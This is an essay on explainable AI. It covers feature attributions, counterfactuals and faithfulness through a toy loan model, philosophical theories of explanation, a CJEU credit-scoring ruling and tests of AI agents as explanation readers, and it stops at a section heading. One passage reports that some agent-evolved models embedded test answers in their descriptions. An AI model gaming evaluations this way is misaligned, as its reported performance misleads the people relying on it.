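# Social Aspects of AI Explanations: Human Understanding, Formal Frameworks and Grounding

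## What an AI explanation is and in what sense it is social

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the study of how to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It mainly studies trained models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to past examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. MYCIN, a research system of the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, used hand-written rules, so its users could ask why it had reached a diagnosis and see the rules that led to it. A trained model usually contains no such rules. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes functions whose internal state consists of millions of interdependent values, which may be too complex for anyone to understand fully.

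A model can score well on a test without working for sensible reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. Their explanation method, LIME, showed that the prediction for one message relied partly on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either belief. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

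People affected by a decision have their own reasons to ask for an explanation. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows some decisions with legal or similarly serious effects to be made by a machine alone, but entitles the person to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the outcome. The law mentions an explanation only in a recital, part of its preamble, and scholars dispute whether this creates a right to one. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) takes the view that a right to contest presupposes some explanation, because nobody can properly contest a decision without understanding it at least in part. An algorithm's complexity is only one reason people may lack the explanation they want. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, reports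 the computer scientist Ed Felten's point that a firm may keep an algorithm secret, and that people who understand it well may still want to know how its results fit with law or morality.

### A refused loan, and what the applicant might receive

Take a bank whose model reads an applicant's figures, scores the debt as high or not high and the income as low or not low, and then applies one rule:

refuse the loan if debt is high OR income is low.

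In this example, a bank's model refuses a loan to anyone with high debt or low income. It refuses an applicant who has both, and three people ask why: the applicant, the loan officer who handles her case, and an auditor who checks the bank's lending. Real credit models are much larger, but a one-line rule lets anyone check whether an explanation is right. In the scenario that State and colleagues put to legal experts, the model produced a risk score, and the bank lent only when the score was below 0.5.

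A feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. SHAP, one method of this kind, borrows the Shapley value from game theory: it adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each of them makes. Write 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and start from an applicant with neither problem. If high debt comes first, it moves the output from 0 to 1, and low income then adds nothing. If low income comes first, it takes the whole change. The averages are

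debt: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½

income: ½(1 − 1) + ½(1 − 0) = ½

so the applicant learns that debt and income counted equally. She does not learn whether she has to mend one of them or both. A bank that refused only applicants with high debt AND low income would send her exactly the same scores.

A rule states conditions under which the model gives a certain output. "If debt is high, refuse" is a correct rule for her case, though it leaves out her income. LORE, a method that State and colleagues used, returns one rule that covers the actual decision and another that leads to a different decision.

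A counterfactual describes a similar case in which the output would have been different. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) gives examples from lending, including a statement to an applicant that the lender would have granted $8,000 over 36 months. For the refused applicant, the nearest approved application differs from hers in both debt and income, because changing only one would leave the other ground for refusal in place.

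Written reasons are explanations in ordinary sentences. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes free-text reasons for a prediction from chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model generates before its answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" to mean how convincing an explanation is to people, and "faithfulness" to mean how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. For example, the bank might write, "Your debts are too large for someone on your income." This explanation is plausible but not faithful, because the model never compares the two figures. Sun adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps its user to reach a goal.

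### The parties to an explanation

The explanandum is the thing to be explained, here the refusal of one loan. The explainer gives the explanation and may be a person, a program or the model itself. The explainee is the person meant to receive it. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) points out that the explaining system and the explained system can be separate. In its example, a phone app can explain what a smart coffee machine did. Much of XAI works this way. SHAP, for example, is a separate program from the credit model it explains.

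Leue and colleagues compared four earlier definitions and then defined an explanation as a piece of information that contributes to a representative of some target group understanding an explanandum, in a context and with a goal. "Contributes" is deliberately weaker than the wording of one earlier definition, which required that the information *make* any representative of the group understand. Under that definition, a letter that helped an applicant but left her with one open question would not have counted. The weaker wording fits ordinary speech better, but almost any helpful fact then counts as an explanation, and Leue and colleagues propose adding the goodness and correctness of an explanation to the definition.

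An explanation is supposed to change the explainee's mental model, her own picture of how a system works, which she uses to predict what it will do. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, cites the social psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for explanations because they want a stable model of someone or something that they can use for prediction and control. Suppose the applicant wrongly believes that the bank weighs debt against income, and so expects approval once she has paid off her loans. A good explanation would correct that prediction before she acts on it.

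### Process, product and social process

"Explanation" can mean something people do or something they produce. Miller separates the doing into two activities, so his division has three parts.

The cognitive process is the reasoning that finds an explanation, by identifying the causes of an event and selecting which of them to cite. In the loan case, a person or a program establishes that both debt and income met the conditions for refusal, then decides whether to mention one or both. Miller's findings on how people select causes, and on the comparisons implicit in their why-questions, are relevant to the formal definitions of explanation. The product is the result of this reasoning, such as the scores, the rule or the letter. In the social process, the explainer passes knowledge to the explainee, generally through some interaction, aiming to give them enough information to understand the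 causes. Miller adds that the parties can also have other aims.

His division is still in use, though not always in its original form. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) assigns the cognitive process to the explainee, who reasons from the information received to the best cause. The two versions are compatible, since both parties do some reasoning. But if the cognitive process belongs to the explainer, a program has completed it once it has found and selected the causes, whereas if it belongs to the explainee, the hard part may begin only when that person receives the explanation.

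The division shows that most XAI methods leave out the social process of explaining something to someone. They automate the search for influential inputs and deliver a product. Miller holds that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to a person is causal attribution and need not amount to an explanation. Mittelstadt and colleagues make a related complaint about the simplified models that many methods use to approximate a complicated one. They compare these models to approximations in physics, which are useful to experts who know where they fail but can mislead lay people who don't. The dispute is partly about the word "explanation", but even technical definitions can involve a recipient. Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as presenting "textual or visual artifacts that provide qualitative understanding" of how the input relates to the prediction, which requires a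 person who understands it.

### Three senses of "social"

Researchers who call explanation social may mean that it has a recipient, that the explainer and recipient exchange information, or that roles and expectations govern how the two behave. These claims differ in strength, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The weakest claim, and the hardest to deny, is that an explanation has a recipient. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a lending case in which recipients want different things. A loan officer wants to check a recommendation and can do so by looking at similar applicants who got the same result. A refused applicant wants a few factors that he could change. A bank executive wants assurance that the model is reasonable in most cases, and a regulator wants to see whether the system as a whole complies with the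 law. Recipients' needs also differ in the toy model. The applicant needs to hear that both debt and income must change, while the loan officer may only need confirmation that the applicant's figures meet the bank's conditions. The auditor can do little with the applicant's case alone, since the refusal fits an OR rule and an AND rule equally well, and has to see the rule itself or a range of decisions. Keenan and Sokol (2023), in *Mind the Gap!*, conclude more generally that a single explanation optimised for objectives fixed in advance may fail because people differ in what they know and what they intend.

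Leue and colleagues treat explaining as a process in which information passes in both directions, several times if necessary, until the need for explanation is sufficiently met. A designer quoted in *Questioning the AI* (2020) similarly said that once people trust a system, their questions go "from broad to ultra-specific". *Explainers' Mental Representations of Explainees' Needs in Everyday Explanations* (2024) describes explainer and explainee negotiating which aspects of the thing being explained to address. Katharina Rohlfing and colleagues made the strongest claim in 2021, arguing that explanations can only succeed if explainer and explainee construct them together, as *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022) reports. This seems too strong, because people learn from textbooks and letters without being able to ask them questions. It is easier to defend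 the weaker claim that an explainer who gets no reply cannot find out what the explainee missed. Most XAI methods had this limitation when Arya and colleagues surveyed them. Like much of the literature, their own toolkit offered static explanations, which do not change in response to feedback.

Explanations are also social in that they depend on roles and expectations, even where there is no exchange. When a teacher asks a pupil to explain something the teacher already knows, both understand the request as a test. Mueller and colleagues point to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, which concern the quality, quantity, relevance and manner of what a speaker contributes. A needless explanation can therefore do harm, because it may suggest to the explainee that she has not understood something she understands well. In the loan case the roles are partly legal, since the bank owes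 its customer certain information and she has a right to contest the decision. Their interests may also conflict. A printed refusal notice is social in this sense and has a recipient, but it involves no conversation. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) takes this sense of "social" furthest and proposes embedding explanations in institutional practices, so that affected communities can contest or reshape the use of AI.

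### What it adds to call an explanation an artefact

An artefact is a thing that people make for a purpose. A chart of SHAP scores is an artefact even though a program draws it, because someone designed the program to produce charts for readers. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (2026), a study of how to explain technical artefacts, holds that understanding an artefact requires knowing both how it is built and why its makers designed it that way. The study is about the object being explained, but the questions of how it came about and what it is for apply equally to the explanation.

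The second question involves a standard beyond accuracy. The scores of ½ and ½ are correct, but they are a poor explanation for an applicant who wants to know what to change, because they fit two rules that call for different actions. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) treats explanation as a design problem that starts with who will use it, and warns that explanations can mislead when they do not match their users' needs. The legal experts in the study by State and colleagues applied a similar standard. They found the explanations of a credit decision hard to understand and lacking in information, and their view of whether an explanation complied with the GDPR depended closely on whether it let people exercise their rights. The study used nine questionnaires and six interviews about a hypothetical bank, so it is better evidence of how legal experts judge explanations than of how well explanations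 serve customers.

An explanation, as an artefact, can serve different purposes. Mittelstadt and colleagues list legal compliance, debugging, learning from a system, and trust between the system and the people subject to it. The explainer and the explainee may also want different things. Miller allows that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes serve better than the true cause. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that the explainee wants to understand how the decision came about, not to be persuaded that it was correct, even when it was.

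## Is human understanding the primary goal of an explanation?

Many researchers in explainable AI would say yes, but they mean different things by it. Some hold that a text or chart is an explanation only if a person can understand it. Others hold that understanding is what separates a good explanation from a bad one. Still others make the weaker claim that understanding is one useful effect among several. These claims need different arguments, and a counterexample to one may not refute another.

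### Three versions of the claim

In the definitional version, something is an explanation only if somebody can understand it. *XAI Handbook* (Palacio, Lucieri et al., 2021) defines an explanation as the process of describing one or more facts, which can be as basic as the values of a network's parameters, and adds that the description must facilitate "the understanding of aspects related to said facts (by a human consumer)". By the first part alone, a program that printed every number in a bank's model would have explained the model. The second part excludes the printout if no person could learn anything from it. Leue and colleagues give a definition of the same kind. Other definitions leave out the recipient. Of those that Palacio and colleagues collected, one equates explanation with assigning causal responsibility, and another with approximating a complex model by a different model.

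The evaluative version holds that explanations should be judged by the understanding they produce, however explanation is defined. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a selected group of explainees, and they want evaluations to prioritise that group's understanding over other metrics. They contrast explainability with transparency, which gives access to a model's workings without necessarily producing understanding. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that if the purpose of an explanation is to make a model or decision understandable to its stakeholders, researchers have to know what that understanding consists in before they can say whether a method achieves it.

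The instrumental version treats understanding as one purpose of explanations. In *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2026) say that explanations serve multiple functions, but they single out learning as the one to design for. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) describe explaining as a goal-directed activity in a particular situation. On their account, the quality of an explanation depends on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts. The right measure of an explanation then depends on its goal, which may be understanding or something else.

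Suppose the bank sends its refused applicant an accurate letter in a language she cannot read. The letter is still an explanation under the definitional version, because somebody could understand it. It is a bad explanation for her under the evaluative version. It could still be useful under the instrumental version, for instance as a record for an auditor to consult later.

### The argument from purpose

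Researchers seldom set out the case for the claim in full. It can take this form:

1. People make explanations for a purpose, and the right way to judge a thing made for a purpose is by how well it serves that purpose.
2. The purpose of explaining is that someone understands.
3. Where the explanation is of an AI system, the one who must understand is a human.

These premises imply the evaluative version, that an explanation of an AI system should be judged by the human understanding it gives. They do not establish the definitional version. Just as a blunt knife is still a knife, an explanation that fails to give understanding can still be an explanation.

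One difficulty with the first premise is that the explainer and the explainee may have different purposes. A bank might write to a customer mainly to stop her from asking again, and a letter full of jargon may do that very well. But such a letter works only because customers expect explanations to tell them something. The bank is exploiting the purpose that explanations already have, much as a liar exploits the fact that people usually tell the truth. So the premise can still hold if "purpose" means what explainees reasonably expect from an explanation rather than what the explainer privately wants.

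### Explanations as acts and as facts in the world

A more radical objection is that explanations are not things people make at all. This contrasts most sharply with the account in Peter Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), which begins with the act of explaining. On his account, a person who explains something utters words intending to make it understandable by giving the audience knowledge of a correct answer to their question. A sentence or diagram counts as an explanation because of its connection with such acts. Philosophers call accounts like this pragmatic because they take into consideration the people involved and the occasion. Bas van Fraassen's theory of why-questions is another pragmatic account.

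Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim left the audience out of their 1948 account of explanation. They treated an explanation as an argument whose premises, including at least one general law, logically imply a description of the event. In the loan case, the premises might be that the model refuses everyone whose debt is high or whose income is low, and that this applicant's debt is high. These premises imply that the model refuses her, regardless of who reads the argument. Hempel later compared explanations to mathematical proofs. People do speak of proving something *to* somebody, but a proof can be valid even if it baffles a pupil, and logicians can study its validity without mentioning any reader.

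Wesley Salmon, and later Carl Craver, went further and defended what philosophers call the ontic view, that explanations are facts in the world. On this view, the causes and mechanisms that produced an event are its explanation, and a text merely describes them. The explanation of the applicant's refusal would then be what happened inside the bank's computer, and it would have existed even if nobody had asked about it. If that is right, the first premise is about descriptions of explanations, not explanations themselves.

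Part of this disagreement comes from ordinary language, which allows both "her debt explains the refusal" and "the loan officer explained the refusal". The ontic view fits the first sentence, and Achinstein's account fits the second. XAI researchers produce charts, rules and letters, so their work is closer to what the loan officer does, and they need a way to judge it even if the ontic view is correct. They can't judge it by truth alone, because a single process has many true descriptions that differ in what they leave out. For example, the two ½ scores for debt and income are accurate, but so is a printout of the bank's source code.

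The ontic view is more persuasive as a limit on what people may offer as an explanation. If the bank's letter describes a process that never took place, it has not explained the refusal, even if the applicant feels she understands it better. Pragmatists differ on how strictly to apply this limit. Achinstein's explainer intends to give a correct answer. Páez would relax the requirement that an explanation be true, arguing that many machine learning models make it impossible to meet, and recommends approximate models as the best route to understanding. Nyrup and colleagues still count faithfulness among the things that determine an explanation's quality. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, says that explanations are "not purely objective artefacts", because the recipient's beliefs and background shape how she interprets them, and her interpretation may differ from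 the analyst's. That seems correct, but there can still be a fact about what the bank's model did.

Suppose the bank writes the applicant a clear and accurate letter and she never opens it. On the ontic view this makes no difference, because the causes of the refusal are the same. It makes no difference on Hempel's view either, because an argument can be valid without being read. Perhaps surprisingly, the letter also counts as an explanation under the definitional version, as long as that version requires only that somebody *could* understand it. If actual understanding were required, the letter would become an explanation only when she read and understood it, which is hard to believe. Under the evaluative version, the letter can be judged by what a typical applicant would get from it, just as pharmacists can call a medicine effective while it is still in its box. Still, the bank has not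 explained anything to her. If most customers throw such letters away, better wording won't help, and the bank would have to change how it reaches them.

### Mechanistic interpretability and the explanation too large to follow

The ontic view is used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations of neural networks. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines this field as the search for explanations with four properties. These explanations are *model-level*, meaning they concern the network itself and not the larger software system around it. They are *causal-mechanistic*, tracing every step from cause to effect. They are *falsifiable*, so evidence could show them to be wrong. They are also *ontic*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi take to mean that they consist of real entities, in contrast to "epistemic"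 explanations, which may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real in order to help someone understand or predict.

Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), uses everyday examples to distinguish two of these properties. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" gives a series of causes, but it isn't ontic for anyone who doesn't believe in the aether. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" refers to real things but gives no series of steps.

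This sense of "ontic" is milder than Salmon's and Craver's, since an explanation can refer to real entities and still be a text that a researcher wrote for readers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi come closer to the stricter view. They say that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, the "ur-explanation", which researchers extract. This ur-explanation consists of the network's computations over the representations it has learned. An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches these computations at every stage. The intermediate values *s*ᵢ that it gives for each layer *i* should be close to the network's own values *x*ᵢ throughout the chosen set of inputs. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the outputs agree.

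Suppose the bank's loan program gives an applicant one point for high debt and one for low income, and refuses anyone with at least one point. The rule "refuse if debt is high OR income is low" gives the same decision as the program for every possible applicant, so it is behaviourally faithful. But it is less faithful by the stricter measure, because the program adds up points, reaching 2 for an applicant with both problems, and the OR rule contains no total. Someone who wants to modify the program needs to know about the points, but the applicant doesn't, so the OR rule is probably the better explanation for her.

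Ayonrinde and Jaburi would accept this. They call explanations "vehicles for understanding" and argue that only compressions that help someone understand are explanations, since a zip file compresses data without making it clearer. They also hold that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's existing concepts and expectations, and on what she wants to do. A guarantee about a safety-critical system, for example, requires more precision than a rough attempt to steer one. On their account, an explanation's correctness depends on the facts about the network, but its quality also depends on the interpreter's needs. Their version of the ontic view is therefore compatible with the evaluative claim about understanding.

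On a strict ontic view, an accurate description of a circuit, the part of a network that carries out some task, lacks nothing as an explanation even if it runs to ten million steps. Researchers are already in a similar position with every network they study. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, they know all of its weights, can compute its output for any input and can intervene at any point with arbitrary precision, but they still do not understand it. If an accurate and complete description were enough, the file containing the weights would already be the explanation, and there would be no need for mechanistic interpretability. This seems to me the clearest reason to think that researchers in the field want more than correct descriptions.

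Sokol and Flach illustrate the same gap with decision trees, models that reach an output through a series of simple questions. Anyone can inspect a tree of any size, but a person who can follow a small tree from start to finish will get lost in a large one.

It is unclear whether a description of the ten-million-step circuit counts as an explanation on the definitional version, because "can understand" might mean one person in an afternoon or a team with good software over ten years. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a generous reading in their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of complexity, given enough time, concise explanations and aids to memory. The weak form claims this for most of the important behaviour. They present both as conjectures and do not argue that either is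 true. Networks might instead use "alien concepts" that no translation could make understandable to humans. If a circuit depended on such concepts, an accurate description of it would be an explanation on the ontic view but could never be one on the definitional version. Length is a lesser obstacle, because researchers can divide a long description into parts and summarise them, though this loses some precision.

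### Understanding and the purposes beyond it

One objection to the second premise, that the purpose of explaining is understanding, is that people usually want an explanation in order to do something. The applicant wants a loan, and the bank's engineers want to find a fault. If the bank told the applicant, "Pay off €5,000 and apply again", she could act on this without understanding the model.

*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) gives a sociological account in which understanding matters but need not be very deep. It draws on Niklas Luhmann, who held that people construct their own thoughts in response to what others say, rather than receiving others' thoughts through communication. When people explain their actions, their listeners learn nothing about their neurons and do not mind. For Esposito, an explanation succeeds if the partner "understands enough to respond,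 object, elaborate". A machine can meet this standard with reformulations that leave its inner workings obscure, provided that users can exercise some control over the results.

The instruction about the €5,000 shows why such purposes usually depend on understanding. The applicant's income is also low, so if she followed the advice, she would be refused again. If she had understood the rule, she could have seen that the advice was incomplete. She could also have worked out what to do if she lost her job or if her partner applied instead. Understanding therefore helps with actions that the author of an instruction did not foresee. This supports a revised second premise, that understanding is the immediate purpose of explaining and often serves a further one.

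The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing insufficient. The GDPR entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

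An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer should receive much more: the personal data used in the assessment, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check this information.

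The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the main purpose of information about an automated decision is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly unless they understand the reasons for it. The customer therefore had a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". This largely settles the dispute over whether the GDPR contains such a right. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the right on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

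Under this reasoning, the ultimate goal is to contest the decision, and understanding is a condition for reaching it. A formula can still be an explanation. The loan model's one-line rule is a formula that most applicants could follow. The suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual, and the refused applicant would find that more useful than "equal weighting", which has the same fault as the scores of ½ and ½.

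Esposito accepts that an explanation may use different information than the machine did. The judgment allows a simplified account, but the account must describe the procedure "actually applied". A company that clearly described a procedure it had not followed would fail to meet its duty, whatever the customer believed.

The Court also held that a company must give the supervisory authority or court even the information it considers a trade secret, and that the authority or court then decides how much the customer may see. A judge may therefore receive the formula while the customer receives an account in plain language. The Court was interpreting a phrase in a statute, so its ruling can't settle what philosophers ought to call an explanation. The phrase itself was also unclear. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR stress that the information must be useful, the Spanish and Polish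 versions that it must be important, and the English and German words can also mean that it must be intelligible. The judges treated these meanings as complementary.

### When the reader is another AI

The third premise requires the reader to be human, and researchers often build this into their terms. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, says that interpreting an AI system means explaining what it is doing in terms humans can understand. He separates explainability, mainly for end users, from interpretability, mainly for scientists, but both have human audiences. Palacio and colleagues explicitly hold that when machines consume an explanation and no human is involved, it no longer explains anything and has become part of a verification system, because understanding can be thought of as unique to humans.

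"Verification" is a good word for what some machine readers do. A bank might run a program that checks the feature attributions for each decision and raises an alarm when the applicant's postcode gets a high score. The program only compares a number with a threshold, and nobody would say it had received an explanation. In 2021, most machine readers worked roughly this way.

*Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents, which now carry out whole data analyses, need statistical tools they can interpret, whereas existing tools suit people. Singh and colleagues had coding agents repeatedly rewrite a prediction model, looking for versions that predicted well and that a language model could interpret. To test interpretability, they gave a language model only the printed description of a fitted model and asked what that model would predict for a certain input, which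 input mattered most, or what value of an input would produce a given output. They wrote 200 such tests and kept 157 of them out of the search. The most accurate existing model in the comparison passed 17% of these held-out tests. One of the new models predicted almost as well and passed 71%.

They then gave a collection of the new models to four AI agents, which used them to answer questions about 13 datasets. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, graded each analysis against one by human experts, and the agents' scores rose by 8% to 73%. Pointing the agents to existing packages of interpretable models did not produce comparable gains. On a mortgage dataset, the printed description showed a small effect of gender, and one agent's average score rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. An agent that reads a model's description to find out whether gender affects mortgage decisions is using it much as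 a human analyst would, and not just for verification.

There are reasons to be cautious about the agents' gains. Some of the evolved models scored well on the tests used in the search but much worse on the others, and Singh and colleagues found that these models often had answers to the test questions written into their printed descriptions. A related problem affects studies in which a language model stands in for a human explainee. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, with and without explanations of how the classifiers behaved. On several datasets, the language models scored above 0.7 when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. Half of the test cases were ones the classifier had got wrong, so giving the correct answer every time would have scored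 0.5. To reach 0.7, the language models had to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which they did without seeing any of its predictions.

Adding explanations made only a small difference. In one comparison, a language model had to use biographies to tell dentists, physicians and surgeons apart. One explanation method associated "dentist" with dentistry, teeth and board certification, and another listed scholarship and professors as counting against it. Both methods had the same average score. When Poché and colleagues replaced the category names with neutral labels, to stop the language models from relying on general knowledge, the best "explanation" revealed which label stood for which category but nothing about how the classifier worked. They note that their results do not prove that the language models ignored the explanations. But a good score from an AI reader is weak evidence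 that it has learned anything from an explanation, let alone that a person would. The tests by Singh and colleagues are less open to the shortcut of using general knowledge, because they used invented data.

It also matters whether a person could follow the description that an agent reads. If so, the description is an explanation even by the definitional version, which requires only that somebody could understand the text, not that anybody has read it. Palacio and colleagues can exclude it only because they tie explanation to the human who actually receives it. A text that only an AI could follow is harder to classify. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their tests measure whether humans can interpret the models. Calling such a text an explanation would mean accepting that an AI can understand, or that understanding isn't necessary. Judged by its function, though, the text would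 give one system information about how another works, which the first would use to predict and reason. It is difficult to see what the word "verification" adds to that.

In many systems, people receive explanations of a model through another AI. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes language-model agents that take SHAP scores, plan an explanation for a particular audience, write it, and check it before anyone sees it. It cites studies in which people relied on a model inappropriately because the explanations did not suit them, even though the underlying evidence was technically correct. Agents may therefore interpret the scores correctly and still produce an explanation that its reader cannot use.

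That suggests a better defence of the third premise than the claim that only humans understand. The applicant is the one who has to live with the refusal and has the right to contest it. An AI agent could read the bank's rule for her and draft her complaint, but she would still have to understand enough to decide whether to send it. This reason applies to explanations owed to a person, so it does not justify requiring a human reader when one program describes a model to another and no person's decision depends on the description.

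## What it is to understand an explanation, and how it is tested

The refused applicant has to understand the bank's decision well enough to judge whether to contest it. Suppose a letter tells her that high debt and low income are each enough for a refusal. People use the word "understand" for several things she might be able to do after reading it.

She might be able to predict what the model will do with other applications, or to answer what-if questions, such as whether the bank would have lent to her if she had no debts. She might know the steps by which the model gets from her figures to a refusal. She might be able to use the letter to work out what to change before she applies again. Or she might just feel that she understands.

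A person can have one of these without the others. A loan officer who has seen a thousand decisions may predict the next one correctly without being able to state the rule. The engineer who wrote the rule knows exactly how it works, but may not know what a person on a low income could do about it. And a customer can feel that she understands a letter she has misread.

Some what-if questions are equivalent to prediction questions. If a model considers only an applicant's figures, asking whether it would have approved her without her debts is the same as asking what it would decide for someone else with her income and no debts. What-if questions about the model itself are harder. To say what would happen if the bank stopped considering income, the applicant has to know that the bank could remove the income check without changing the rest of the rule.

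### Comprehension and enabledness

*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) reduces the varieties of understanding to two types. Comprehension is "knowing that", knowledge a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how" to do or decide something. Both range from shallow to deep, and what counts as deep depends on the subject and the explainee's goal.

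One of their examples is a short computer program that prints the song about 99 bottles, repeating a few lines while a counter runs down to zero. A learner with shallow comprehension knows what the program prints and when the lines repeat. With deep comprehension, she sees that the repeated lines change the number that decides whether they repeat again, and she may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness lets her start the song at 77, while deep enabledness lets her rearrange the program to correct "1 bottles".

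Native speakers of English use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly, though many could not explain the difference. Someone else may have read a lot about spinning wool and still not know how fast to draw out the fibre. Buschmeier and colleagues think such extreme cases are rare, because doing something complicated in unfamiliar circumstances usually takes some knowledge of how it works. They hold that people need a good deal of both types of understanding to have agency, the ability to control and adapt the systems around them.

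They apply the scheme to a bank's website that offers counterfactual explanations. The customer knows how to read such explanations but knows little about lending. By asking what would have happened with a different income, loan amount or term, she learns how the figures interact. For instance, small changes to several may work better than a large change to one. With more experimenting, she learns to predict the decisions and finds out which loans she could get.

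With the toy model, the applicant could cover every case with three questions. She already knows that the bank refuses someone with high debt and low income. She asks what would happen if she removed only the debt, if she raised only her income, and if she did both. The answers are refusal, refusal and approval. She now knows that either problem alone leads to a refusal, which she could not have learned from the scores of ½ and ½. A model with twenty yes-or-no inputs has 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million, and she would have to generalise from the few she tried.

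Some philosophers would say that the applicant now understands something rather than merely knowing it, because understanding connects separate facts into a structured whole. Buschmeier and colleagues set this debate aside and treat the difference as marginal. The loan example gives some support to both sides. The applicant could know that her debt was high, that her income was low and that the bank considered both, and still not see that fixing only one would not help. But perhaps she only lacks one more piece of knowledge, the rule.

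In *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano describe understanding as a private mental process that others can only infer from outward signs. The applicant claims to understand when she nods or ticks "satisfied" on a form, but asking whether a second earner in the household would count towards her income is better evidence, because it shows that she has grasped at least part of the rule. Buschmeier and colleagues mention research on dental training in which supervisors relied more on how students moved to look into a patient's mouth than on what the students told them.

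### The feeling of understanding

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) checked people's confidence in their own understanding. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step accounts of how four of these things work, including the causes that link the steps. Next they tried to answer a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

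The second ratings were lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts (such as the names of capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks "How does this work?" may want either kind of knowledge. A person trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker probably wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves.

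This fits Buschmeier and colleagues' expectation that people misjudge their comprehension more easily than their enabledness. Someone who can't cook pasta finds out when they try, but someone with a wrong theory of how a zip works may never notice. It is less clear what people learn when their ratings fall. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. Part of the fall may therefore reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap.

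*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem especially prone to overestimate their understanding when somebody has just explained something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may believe they "know" whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. These points don't come from tests of explanations of AI models, but they are reasons not to evaluate such explanations by asking customers whether they understood.

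The illusion is also a reason not to set a very demanding standard of understanding. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) concludes that lay people's understanding of mechanisms is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that scientists may not be so different. If an explanation of the loan model succeeded only when customers could describe the whole mechanism, hardly any would succeed, including those that people use perfectly well.

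### How a simulatability test runs

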